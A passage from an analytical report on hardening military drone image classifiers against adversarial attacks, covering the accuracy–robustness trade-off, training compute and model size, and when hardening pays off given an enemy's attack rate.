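Some researchers think the objective used in adversarial training causes the conflict. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary farther from the training images than robustness requires. The boundary then cuts into areas that belong to other classes, where the network misclassifies clean images. Wang and colleagues list results for HAT, another 2022 method that tries to avoid pushing the boundary too far. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, HAT has a higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial training (59.2 percent against 56.6) but a lower robust accuracy (23.8 percent against 25.0).

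Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, consider the target itself mistaken. Suppose an image is blurry enough that it shows a truck with a probability of 60 percent, and that a small alteration lowers this to 50 percent. The usual formula requires the model to answer "60 percent" for both versions. Pang and colleagues would have it answer 60 for the original and 50 for the altered one. With p for the true probabilities, $p_\theta$ for the model's, and D for a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the two targets are:

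$$\text{usual: } \max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big) \qquad \text{proposed: } \max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

A model that outputs the true probability in every case may still score badly on the usual target, so training moves the network away from the most accurate answers. The proposed target gives that model a perfect score, and accuracy and robustness then agree by definition.

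The true probabilities for altered images are unknown, so nobody can train on the new target directly. Pang and colleagues proved that the new target differs from the usual one by at most a constant C if D is a proper distance. C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. This result led them to replace the usual loss with a squared error. They reached the top ranks of RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using a million computer-generated images as extra training data. Because the images also helped, those rankings don't show how much the new target contributed.

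This explanation fits badly with Yang and colleagues' measurements. If the classes lie several budgets apart, an allowed alteration never changes the true answer, so C is zero and the two targets are the same. Pang and colleagues expect C to be larger for more complex images but can't measure it.

Redefining robustness also wouldn't satisfy the drone's owner. If the crew disguises the truck so well that most vehicles that look like it are civilian, the proposed target rewards the model for answering "something else", even though the vehicle is a military truck.

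The *Robust Alignment* paper, from April 2026, changes both the margin and the target. Wang and colleagues looked at training images that a network gets right but that an attacker can make it get wrong with a tenth of the budget. Using weaker attacks on these borderline images during training barely affected robustness and could raise clean accuracy, whereas using them on the other images made the network much less robust. Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on the borderline images. It also takes two variants of a photograph, such as different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The network is then trained so that its answer for the blend matches a blend of its answers for the unattacked variants.

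| Images and network | Plain adversarial training: clean / robust accuracy (%) | *Robust Alignment* method: clean / robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9 / 46.7 | 83.7 / 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 / 51.0 | 87.5 / 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6 / 25.0 | 58.5 / 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 27.8 |

Both accuracies usually rise, as intended, but the gains are small. For the larger network, the changes in clean accuracy are within the variation between runs.

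The paper's comparison with 11 earlier methods shows that this line of work has advanced slowly. On CIFAR-10 with one medium-sized network, adversarial training combined with a 2018 technique that averages the network's parameters over the course of training gets 83.5 percent clean accuracy and 49.9 percent robust accuracy. The best version of the 2026 method gets 82.8 percent clean accuracy and 51.7 percent robust accuracy. The method with the highest clean accuracy, 85.5 percent, has the lowest robust accuracy, 37.2 percent.

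### Two models instead of one

If one network can't be both accurate and robust, a developer can combine two. *MixedNUTS* (2024) pairs a leading hardened network from RobustBench with a very accurate standard one and computes a weighted average of their outputs. Hardened networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The method exaggerates this difference, so the hardened network determines the answer when its confidence is high and the standard network has more influence otherwise. The method requires no further training of either network, only a search for a few settings.

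The combination has a clean accuracy of 95.2 percent and a robust accuracy of 69.7 percent on CIFAR-10, 83.1 and 41.8 percent on CIFAR-100, and 81.5 and 58.5 percent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, both figures are far above the averages for hardened models in *VanillaBench*, largely because the combination used the best hardened networks available and standard networks trained on large additional datasets. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 4.3 points below that of the best standard model, and the drone's computer would have to run all of its roughly 500 million parameters.

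The theorems of the previous section hold for any classifier, including a mixture of two networks, so the mixture's high scores suggest that single hardened networks lose more accuracy than the images make unavoidable. A related system that trains a third network to mix the two gets 85.2 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 38.7 percent robust accuracy, so even with two networks a developer still has to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy.

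### How far the best robust boundary lies from the ideal one

A mathematical result from October 2026 removes data, model size and training from the question. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two perfect classifiers for a two-class problem. The ideal classifier always chooses the likelier class, so no other has a lower clean error. The best robust classifier has the lowest possible error under attacks of size ε. Geometric accuracy refers to how closely the regions that the two assign to a class coincide. If $A_0$ and $A_\varepsilon$ are those regions, the greatest distance between them, within any bounded part of the input space, obeys these limits:

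$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0)\le C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \ \text{(boundary with corners)} \qquad d(A_\varepsilon, A_0)\le C_1\,\varepsilon\ \ \text{(smooth boundary)}$$

A very small budget therefore moves the best boundary very little. In the rare-class example of Dobriban and colleagues, the best robust classifier with a budget of 0.5 had a clean accuracy 2.5 points below that of the best standard one. Applying the same formulas to a budget of 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.01 points. The boundary moves about a twentieth as far, and the two classes are almost equally likely near the ideal boundary, so changing the answer there lowers accuracy very little.

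The theorem assumes that the likelihood of each class varies continuously, that every input has some chance of occurring, and that one class becomes clearly likelier as inputs move away from the boundary. The data used by Tsipras and colleagues don't meet the first condition, because their strong feature has only two possible values, so the two results don't contradict each other. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the account by Yang and colleagues, in which empty space separates the classes. The theorem and Yang and colleagues' paper both suggest that small perturbation budgets need not reduce accuracy much, but their assumptions can't both hold for the same photographs.

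Morris and colleagues also calculate that the constant $C_1$ typically grows in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR image. Multiplying 3,072 by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96 times the whole brightness range, so the limit is uninformative for such images unless the rest of the constant is tiny. A version of the theorem for limited data requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR images. Networks may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

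### How much of the loss remains

There is only weak evidence that the conflict is inherent in classifying photographs when each pixel can change only slightly. The classes lie far apart, adversarial training loses almost no accuracy on handwritten digits, and people recognize objects despite faint noise. The question is open for changes as large as a new coat of paint, because they may exceed the distance between the classes.

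Limited training data explains more of the loss than anything else considered here. The same WideResNet classified every attacked training image correctly but fewer than half of the attacked new ones, and additional images improved both accuracies. Using 500,000 more photographs in both ordinary and adversarial training cut the gap on CIFAR-10 from 7.9 to 4.6 points. It is less certain whether this loss is inherent. The lower limit that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved holds for every learning method, but only for flat boundaries and particular data. In the staircase problem, robust self-training removes most of the loss.

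There is little evidence so far that better methods alone could remove the loss. With the network and data held fixed, new training targets have gained a point or two at most, or have raised one kind of accuracy while lowering the other. Nobody has explained the remaining 4.6 points. The shortfall in robust accuracy is even harder to explain. If the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to CIFAR-10, a classifier with nearly 100 percent robust accuracy exists, but the best result above is 69.7 percent.

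More training data has been the best remedy so far, but armed forces are likely to be short of it. The accuracy gap was widest for small training sets, and some military collections contain only a few hundred labeled images. A force with hours of unlabeled drone footage could try robust self-training, in which a standard model labels the footage, but the robust model would then learn the standard model's mistakes, such as labeling a new type of truck "something else" every time. Yang and colleagues believe the conflict can be overcome, but they warn that until it is, designers whose systems are rarely attacked may be tempted to give up robustness altogether.

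## The cost in computing, model size and time

Hardening also takes computing, which matters to a military at three stages. The military trains the model at home, on computers as large as it can afford. It then runs the model on every drone or sensor, where a larger network uses more power, adds weight and takes longer to produce a result. Each update also means waiting for a new round of training. Adversarial training affects these three stages very differently.

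### Counting the passes

In a forward pass, a network turns an image into an answer. In a backward pass, the computer works back through the network to calculate how changing the parameters or the image would change the loss. An ordinary training step has one of each. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so the whole step takes about as much as three forward passes.

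*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts the passes in an adversarial training step that uses TRADES and a ten-step attack. The researchers work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center.

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Answer for the unaltered image, which the attack needs | 1 |
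| Ten attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 20 |
| Answers for the unaltered and the attacked image | 2 |
| Backward pass for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The backward passes during the attack need only half the usual computation because they calculate the gradient for the image but not for the parameters. The total of 27 is nine times the computation of an ordinary step. Reusing the first answer would save one pass.

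By the same count, an attack of K steps makes training more expensive by a factor of

$$\frac{2K+7}{3}$$

Using a single attack step lowers the factor from 9 to 3, so most attempts to make adversarial training more efficient use fewer steps.

### The Livermore scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how far a model's loss will fall with more parameters, data or computing. Bartoldson and colleagues developed the first ones for adversarial training. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, they had image generators produce up to 100 million more, at several levels of quality. Their main formula is

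$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the loss that results from too small a network, and the second is the loss from too few images. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower B and E.

With good images, the best way to use more computing is to increase the size of the network and the amount of data at about the same rate. The previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached a robust accuracy of 71.6 percent, about one percentage point higher.

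The largest run used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million different synthetic images, some of them more than once. The resulting model had a robust accuracy of 73.7 percent, compared with a previous best of about 71 percent, and a clean accuracy of 93.7 percent.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, roughly what people achieve on the same images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform that many. The exact number is unreliable because the estimate extends the trend to almost a billion times more computing than the largest run used. But the gains were already small within the range the researchers tested, and they conclude that progress depends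 on better training methods and network designs.

The same figures imply that one of those processors, working at full speed, could carry out 10²¹ operations in about four weeks. Any state that builds military drones can afford that. The cost of training is therefore a weak reason for a force not to harden its models, at least for small classifiers, although the training gives only modest robustness on pictures 32 pixels wide.

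Pan and Yao (2026) cast some doubt on the record. In *FastAT Benchmark*, they warn that a collection of hundreds of millions of generated images may contain some very similar to the test images, which would make a model look more robust than it is. RobustBench's entries end in 2024, so it offers no recent test of the predicted plateau.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100 percent could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images whose attacked versions had fooled their best model. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

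Their accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked versions. If people got all the remaining 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5 percent. GPT-4's would be 85.3 percent.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7 percent of the whole test set. Some no longer showed anything recognizable. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the model, for example seeing a different animal. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent.

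The test was small, and the participants were not independent of the study. The assumption about the other 7,371 images also favors the human score. The finding still complicates the argument by Yang and colleagues, because their robust classifier would keep the original label even for images that people now see as something else. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a model would have to label several percent of the images differently from people.

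### Hardening after ordinary training

The ninefold figure applies when a developer attacks the images at every step of training. The increase is much smaller if the model first learns from unaltered data and the developer attacks the images only in a short final stage.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) measured how much computing adversarial training takes for spam classifiers of different sizes, built on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The researchers trained each model adversarially until an automated attack, which searches for text that changes the model's answer, succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The computing required grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.6 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78). It was about 0.3 percent of the computing used for the initial training of the smallest model and 0.03 percent for the largest.

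A force that adapts a large, ready-made model may thus need very little extra computing to harden it. But sorting spam is a narrow task, and the result depends on training with a strong attack. When the researchers used a weaker attack based on random pieces of text, no model of any size reached the target.

### How large a robust model has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model may need far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit them at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If this number is small, a small alteration can't change the output much. For a model with p parameters that closely fits n training examples of d values each, they proved that

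$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where ε is the amount by which the model's error on the training data is lower than the noise in the labels. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from constants and logarithmic factors".

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. A model with about 50,000 parameters could in principle fit them, but the square root of the total number of image values divided by the number of parameters would be about 55, so the model's output would have to change very steeply in places. To bring that square root down to 1, the model needs 50,000 × 3,072 parameters, or about 150 million.

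The law holds under these conditions:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the model's output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them has nearly the same value for almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example, and mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
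- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow.
- The examples are independent of one another.

The second condition produces the factor d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that condition, and according to Peter's *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), the resulting general limit for models of a given size no longer contains d. For CIFAR-10, that would lower the requirement from 150 million parameters to about 50,000. Peter also proves that the original law still holds when each example depends only on the one before it, which is roughly true of successive frames of drone footage.

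The number of pixels is probably too high a value for d, as Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. They cite estimates of just over 10 dimensions for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet. In a calculation they call highly speculative, they assume some 2,000 dimensions and 14 million images, and suggest that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The hardened models of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. With 40 dimensions, the same number of images would require only about 560 million parameters. ImageNet classifiers also usually train on a subset of little more than a million images, which would lower both parameter estimates about tenfold.

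Experiments on CIFAR-10 show no sign of a threshold at 150 million either. The WideResNet-28-10 that Raghunathan and colleagues hardened classified all its attacked training images correctly, and it is smaller than a 53-million-parameter network in the Livermore study. This doesn't contradict the law, which limits the steepest slope anywhere and leaves out constants. The law also sets no minimum size when a collection is so large that the model is trained on most images only once, because the model then need not fit their labels closely.

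A large model isn't necessarily robust either. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of network stays vulnerable at every size. The law is good evidence that very small networks will be hard to make robust, but a buyer can't use it to calculate how many parameters a truck classifier needs.

### Cheaper ways to train

Adversarial training can use less computing by reusing gradients. A single backward pass can provide both the gradient for the image, which improves the attack, and the gradient for the parameters, which improves the model. "Free" adversarial training shows the network the same batch of images several times and uses both gradients from each pass. Other methods save computing by attacking each image with one large step.

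Pan and Yao tested about 20 such methods on the same small network, ResNet-18, without extra training data. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step attack, with averaged parameters | 117 | 82.4 | 50.5 |
| "Free" training (reused gradients) | 33 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
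| Single step | 33 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| Single step from a random starting point | 32 | 77.7 | 43.1 |
| The same, with smoother convergence | 30 | 80.5 | 48.6 |
| LIET, a 2025 single-step method | 43 | 80.7 | 50.0 |

LIET takes 37 percent as long as the multi-step method and nearly equals its robust accuracy, but its accuracy on ordinary images is 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points lower on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, LIET took 40 percent as long and its accuracy on ordinary images was 3.3 points lower. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent test would be welcome.

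The results of single-step training can vary a lot; with a random starting point, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs. The main danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, such as adding random noise or adapting the size of the attack step.

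Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse, in which accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45 to 0.5 percent in one pass through the training data. Pan repeated the training, saving the model every 25 batches of images, and found that the steep fall took only 75 batches. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent and the training loss hardly changed, so nothing in the training process corrected the collapse.

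A running average of the model's parameters stayed robust much longer. Pan therefore tests the model against a ten-step attack after each pass through the data and replaces it with the average if the model's accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. With this safeguard and a modified loss, four runs on CIFAR-10 ended without a collapse. They averaged 50.5 percent robust accuracy, the same as multi-step training, in about half the time.

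The safeguard leaves little room for error. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one pass, and the final robust accuracy was 7.9 percent. Pan notes that four successes are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53 percent. One run without the safeguard collapsed while still scoring well on the images set aside for checking, so the safeguard would have missed it.

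In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Wang, Ding and Wang try to save memory instead. They take an ordinarily trained network and run one round of adversarial training to see which parameters have the largest gradients. The 5 percent with the largest gradients account for 68 percent of the total. They then continue adversarial training but change only those parameters.

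| Hardening a ViT-B network on CIFAR-10 | Parameters changed | Peak memory (GiB) | Time (hours) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 85.2 million | 6.55 | 4.86 | 85.0 | 41.2 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 3.1 million | 5.58 | 4.84 | 82.6 | 41.6 |

Memory use falls by 15 percent, but training time barely changes because the computer still calculates every gradient. Robust accuracy is slightly higher on this network and 2 to 3 points lower on two others. The method could help a developer whose processor has too little memory for full adversarial training.

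### What the drone has to carry

The drone runs none of the attack steps used in training. Adversarial training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so a hardened network runs as fast as a standard one of the same design. The onboard computing load rises only if the force chooses a larger network to make up for lost accuracy or to gain robustness.

The Livermore figures allow a rough estimate of the computation needed to classify an image. Training took about 7,800 operations per parameter for each image. Dividing that by the 27 passes gives about 290 operations per parameter to classify one 32-by-32 image. A 224-by-224 image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels and needs roughly 49 times as many operations. The network with 79 million parameters would then need about 1.1 trillion operations per image, and the one with 267 million about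 3.8 trillion.

Suppose the drone's computer can carry out 20 trillion operations a second (an invented figure). It could run the smaller network about 18 times a second and the larger one about 5 times. At 30 meters a second, the drone would fly 1.7 meters between results with the smaller network and 5.7 meters with the larger. At four bytes per parameter, the smaller network would take up about 0.3 gigabytes and the larger about 1.1. A faster computer would shorten the delay, but each drone would have to carry and power one, and the force would have to buy them even for drones it expects to lose on their first flight.

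A force can shift part of this burden from the field to home by training a smaller network for longer. According to the Livermore formula, a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with only about 10 percent more training computing. But if the network is so small that the first term of the formula keeps the loss above the target, no amount of data will lower it enough.

Another common approach is distillation, in which a developer trains a large network and then teaches a small one to imitate it. Bubeck and Sellke proved that their limit still applies almost unchanged, because a small network that closely fits the data must be steep somewhere, whatever it learned from. The hardened radar classifiers that Wickramasinghe and colleagues want to shrink for small satellites may therefore lose some robustness.

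### Retraining when tactics change

A trained model becomes less useful when the enemy changes its vehicles or their camouflage, and the force then needs an update. The delay that adversarial training adds depends on how long ordinary retraining takes. A ninefold increase in training time adds eight hours to a one-hour run, which hardly matters, but eight days to a one-day run.

Suppose the enemy introduces new paint every three weeks and ordinary retraining takes one day. A standard model would be up to date for 20 of the 21 days. A model hardened with a ten-step attack would take nine days to retrain and be up to date for 12. If a single-step method cut those nine days to 37 percent of that time, as LIET did on CIFAR-10, the hardened model would be up to date for almost 18 days. Collecting and labeling new photographs would shorten all three periods by the same number of days, so the eight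 extra days of ten-step training would be a larger share of the time left.

More processors can shorten training, and continuing from the previous model usually takes less time than starting again. Small classifiers seem quick to harden anyway, since training took 117 minutes in the ResNet-18 experiment. Retraining time is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for large networks, or for a unit that must update its own drones with a few processors near the front.

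Sparse fine-tuning could make such updates easier to send, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this. If the drones already hold the original network, headquarters only needs to send the 3.1 million changed parameters and a list of their positions. At four bytes each, the parameters take up about 12 megabytes, compared with 341 megabytes for the whole network.

A unit in a hurry has good reason to use single-step training and skip a slow test against strong attacks. It could then deploy a collapsed model without noticing, because a collapse can raise clean accuracy and the model may do well in a quick trial on unaltered trucks.

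## How often an enemy must attack before hardening pays

Adversarial training raises accuracy on attacked images but lowers it on unaltered ones, so a military gains from it only if the enemy attacks often enough. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) criticizes most research for assuming that either every input is attacked or none is. It argues that defending a classifier may not be worthwhile when attacks are rare, because every defense available at the time lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs.

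### The break-even formula

Suppose that hardening lowers accuracy by C percentage points on unaltered inputs and raises it by G points on attacked ones. If the enemy attacks a share q of all inputs, the hardened model makes fewer errors when its gain on those inputs exceeds its loss on the rest:

$$q\,G > (1-q)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

In the invented truck example, C was 7 points and G was 45, so the break-even attack rate is 7/52, or about 13 percent.

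*VanillaBench* gives average accuracies for hardened models but no break-even rates. The rates below come from putting its averages into the formula and assuming that a standard model gets every attacked image wrong. Under that assumption, G equals the hardened model's robust accuracy.

| Test setting | Break-even rate against a standard model of the same architecture (%) | Break-even rate against the best standard model (%) |
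|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12 | 18 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 15 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 35 | 48 |

The rate for CIFAR-100 is high because hardening reduces accuracy more there and gives less protection. With the more reliable accuracy gap of 14 points, the rate falls from 35 to about 30 percent.

A better hardened model lowers the break-even rate. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has a clean accuracy of 93.6 percent, 5.9 points below the best standard model, and a robust accuracy of 75.3 percent. Its break-even rate is 7 percent.

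An enemy who can repaint only his own vehicles may be unable to alter even 15 percent of the inputs. If 5 percent of the vehicles a drone sees are military, repainting all of them alters only 5 percent of the inputs. To alter more, the enemy would have to use decoys or tamper with civilian vehicles. At the ImageNet rate, hardening this drone would never be worthwhile if every error were equally harmful.

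### Errors that cost more than others

If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, G in the formula becomes kG:

$$q > \frac{C}{C+kG}$$

With k = 5, the ImageNet rate falls from 15 to 3.5 percent. At most 5 percent of the vehicles the drone meets can be attacked ones. If the enemy repaints everything, so that the share reaches this maximum, hardening is worthwhile once k exceeds about 3.5.

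k is probably above 1, for two reasons. An enemy with limited time and paint will disguise an air-defense launcher before a supply truck, so the errors it causes will tend to be the more harmful ones. The same painted pattern can also fool every drone that runs the same model, so a force may miss a whole column at once instead of a few scattered trucks.

But k can also be below 1. Paint that hides a truck causes a miss, while some of the extra errors on unaltered images will be civilian trucks labeled as military, which is a worse mistake if the drone then fires. With k = 0.5, the ImageNet rate rises to 27 percent. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, notes that a targeting system may need few false alarms, even if it misses more targets, while a surveillance system may need the opposite. The same pair of models can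 therefore have a higher break-even rate in targeting than in surveillance.

### Attacks the model did not train on

The calculation so far assumes that the enemy uses the kind of attack the model was hardened against. If he uses paint, patches or decoys instead, G may be much smaller. If G fell from 75.3 points to a hypothetical 10 for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, the break-even rate would rise from 7 to 37 percent. The National Academies study found that defenses prepared in advance for known attacks "are not effective for novel attacks", but gave no figure for how much protection remains.

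The radar experiment at China's National University of Defense Technology does provide figures, though only from simulation. Training one network against pixel changes lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6 points. That network breaks even at an attack rate of 3.5 percent if the enemy changes pixels, and at 36 percent if he puts three reflectors on each vehicle. Against one reflector, it did slightly worse than the standard network, so no attack rate would justify using it. The network trained against reflectors breaks even at about 2 percent when the enemy uses three of them.

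The assumption that a standard model fails on every attacked image also favors hardening. It is reasonable when the enemy has a copy of the model. But against an attack that doesn't require a copy, the standard CIFAR models tested by Grabinski and colleagues did at least as well as the hardened ones, which would make G zero or negative.

### When the enemy can choose

An enemy who gains nothing from attacks will stop making them, so the attack rate depends partly on how much the force hardens. The figures for the most robust CIFAR-10 model and the best standard one make a simple game:

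| Model | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5 | 0 |
| Hardened | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Suppose that altering a vehicle is worthwhile to the enemy only if it lowers the force's accuracy by more than 50 points, a figure invented for illustration. An attack lowers a standard model's accuracy by 99.5 points and a hardened model's by 18.3, so the enemy would alter the vehicle only if the force used a standard model.

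Neither standard nor hardened models stay the best choice for every drone. If every drone has a standard model, the enemy attacks all the time, and the force should switch to hardened models. Once every drone has a hardened model, the enemy stops attacking. Standard models would then be 5.9 points more accurate, but if the force goes back to them, the attacks start again.

There is a stable outcome if the force hardens some drones and the enemy can't tell which ones. Let h be the hardened share. The enemy is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the average damage equals his cost:

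$$99.5\,(1-h) + 18.3\,h = 50 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h = \frac{49.5}{81.2} \approx 0.61$$

The force does equally well with either model when the enemy attacks at the break-even rate of 7 percent. So the force hardens about 61 percent of its drones, the enemy alters about 7 percent of what they see, and neither can gain by changing its behavior alone.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reached a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which the defender must choose its classification rule partly at random. In practice, the two sides might keep overshooting this balance because each learns what the other is doing only after a delay.

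In this game, the number of points the enemy loses by attacking changes how much the force hardens but not how often the enemy attacks. If the enemy lost 80 points for altering a vehicle instead of 50, the force would harden 24 percent of its drones, and the attack rate would still be 7 percent. The attack rate stays the same for any loss between 18.3 and 99.5 points. Below that range the enemy always attacks and the force hardens all its drones, and above it the enemy never attacks and the force hardens none.

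### Why successful hardening looks wasted

At a 7 percent attack rate, hardened and unhardened drones both classify 92.3 percent of vehicles correctly. The enemy attacks this rarely only because some drones are hardened. If none were, he would attack everything, and in this example accuracy would fall to zero. An auditor who compared only the two kinds of drone at the 7 percent rate would therefore miss the benefit of adversarial training.

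The force could do better by committing to harden 62 percent of its drones. If the enemy believed the commitment, an attack would no longer be worth mounting, so the attacks would stop and average accuracy would rise from 92.3 to 95.8 percent.

Such a rule would be hard to defend inside the force. Units with standard models would see 99.5 percent accuracy and units with hardened ones 93.6 percent, and nobody would have seen an attack for months. Every unit commander would have a reason to ask for the standard model, and if enough of them got it, the attacks would return. This weakens the claim that forces will buy robustness unprompted, at least where units or program offices decide separately. A defense ministry could impose the rule itself, but it would have to keep enforcing it while its own records seemed to show that the rule only reduced accuracy.

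Records also omit many successful attacks. When paint hides a truck from a drone, the log shows only that the drone detected no truck. A force with standard models might therefore be under constant attack and believe that attacks are rare.

### Cars, antivirus software and weapons

Hoffman (2021) describes the same trade-off less mathematically in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a policy paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using an example from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. A developer can build a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions, or one that crashes once in a hundred thousand miles but is harder to fool. Hoffman thinks the developer could reasonably choose the first car if few people have both the means and the motive to attack it, but that the second makes more sense if the threat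 is much higher.

The second car has nine more ordinary crashes per million miles, so it is safer only if it prevents more than nine attacker-caused crashes per million miles. Sabotage on public roads would have to be extraordinarily common to cause that many crashes, but a self-driving supply truck in a war zone might face that much.

The choice is harder for antivirus software, because the unaltered inputs are hostile too. The software has to catch both ordinary malware and malware disguised to fool the model, and hardening may improve detection of one but worsen detection of the other. Hoffman cites experiments by Novo and Morla on the network traffic between malware and the servers that control it. Adversarial training made their detector better at spotting disguised traffic but worse at spotting undisguised traffic.

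Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 malicious files are disguised to fool the detector. A standard detector catches 99 percent of the undisguised files and none of the disguised ones, or 891 in all. A hardened detector catches 90 percent of the undisguised files and 70 percent of the disguised ones, or 880 in all. The hardened detector therefore lets 11 more malicious files through, even with one in ten disguised. A large k is also hard to justify here, because either kind of file can do the same damage once it gets in.

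A single detector often serves customers who face very different enemies. Hoffman describes a commercial vendor whose clients mostly face opportunistic criminals but include an important government network. The vendor has good reason to maximize accuracy across all its clients, but this may leave a weakness that a foreign intelligence service can exploit. A military that buys a commercial model is in the same position as that government network, because the vendor has balanced accuracy and robustness for the rate at which other customers are attacked.

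Hoffman considers cyber defense a harsher setting for machine learning than autonomous weapons. Attackers can probe a network all day and learn from each other's failures, whereas weapons meet the enemy only in separate engagements and the means of attack change more slowly. If so, a drone's classifier might face almost no attacks for years and then a great many for a few weeks, and the average rate would be a poor guide to either period. A force could keep both an ordinary and a hardened model and load the hardened one when attacks begin. This would require few extra resources on the drone, but someone would have to notice the attacks first.

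Hoffman also reports that antivirus vendors generally don't see attacks on their models as a major threat, because other tools catch what the model misses. One runs a suspicious file in an isolated environment and monitors its behavior. C and G should therefore describe the whole system, not just the model. If a second check catches half of all errors, whatever their cause, C and G both halve and the break-even rate stays the same. The rate rises only if the check catches a larger share of errors made under attack than of ordinary errors.

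### Whether the attacks work outdoors

The size of G in the field depends on whether an enemy can carry out these attacks there. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied this for RAND, a US research organization that advises the Pentagon. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), imagines US forces using cameras, radar and intercepted radio traffic to look for a valuable enemy vehicle. It concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research suggests.

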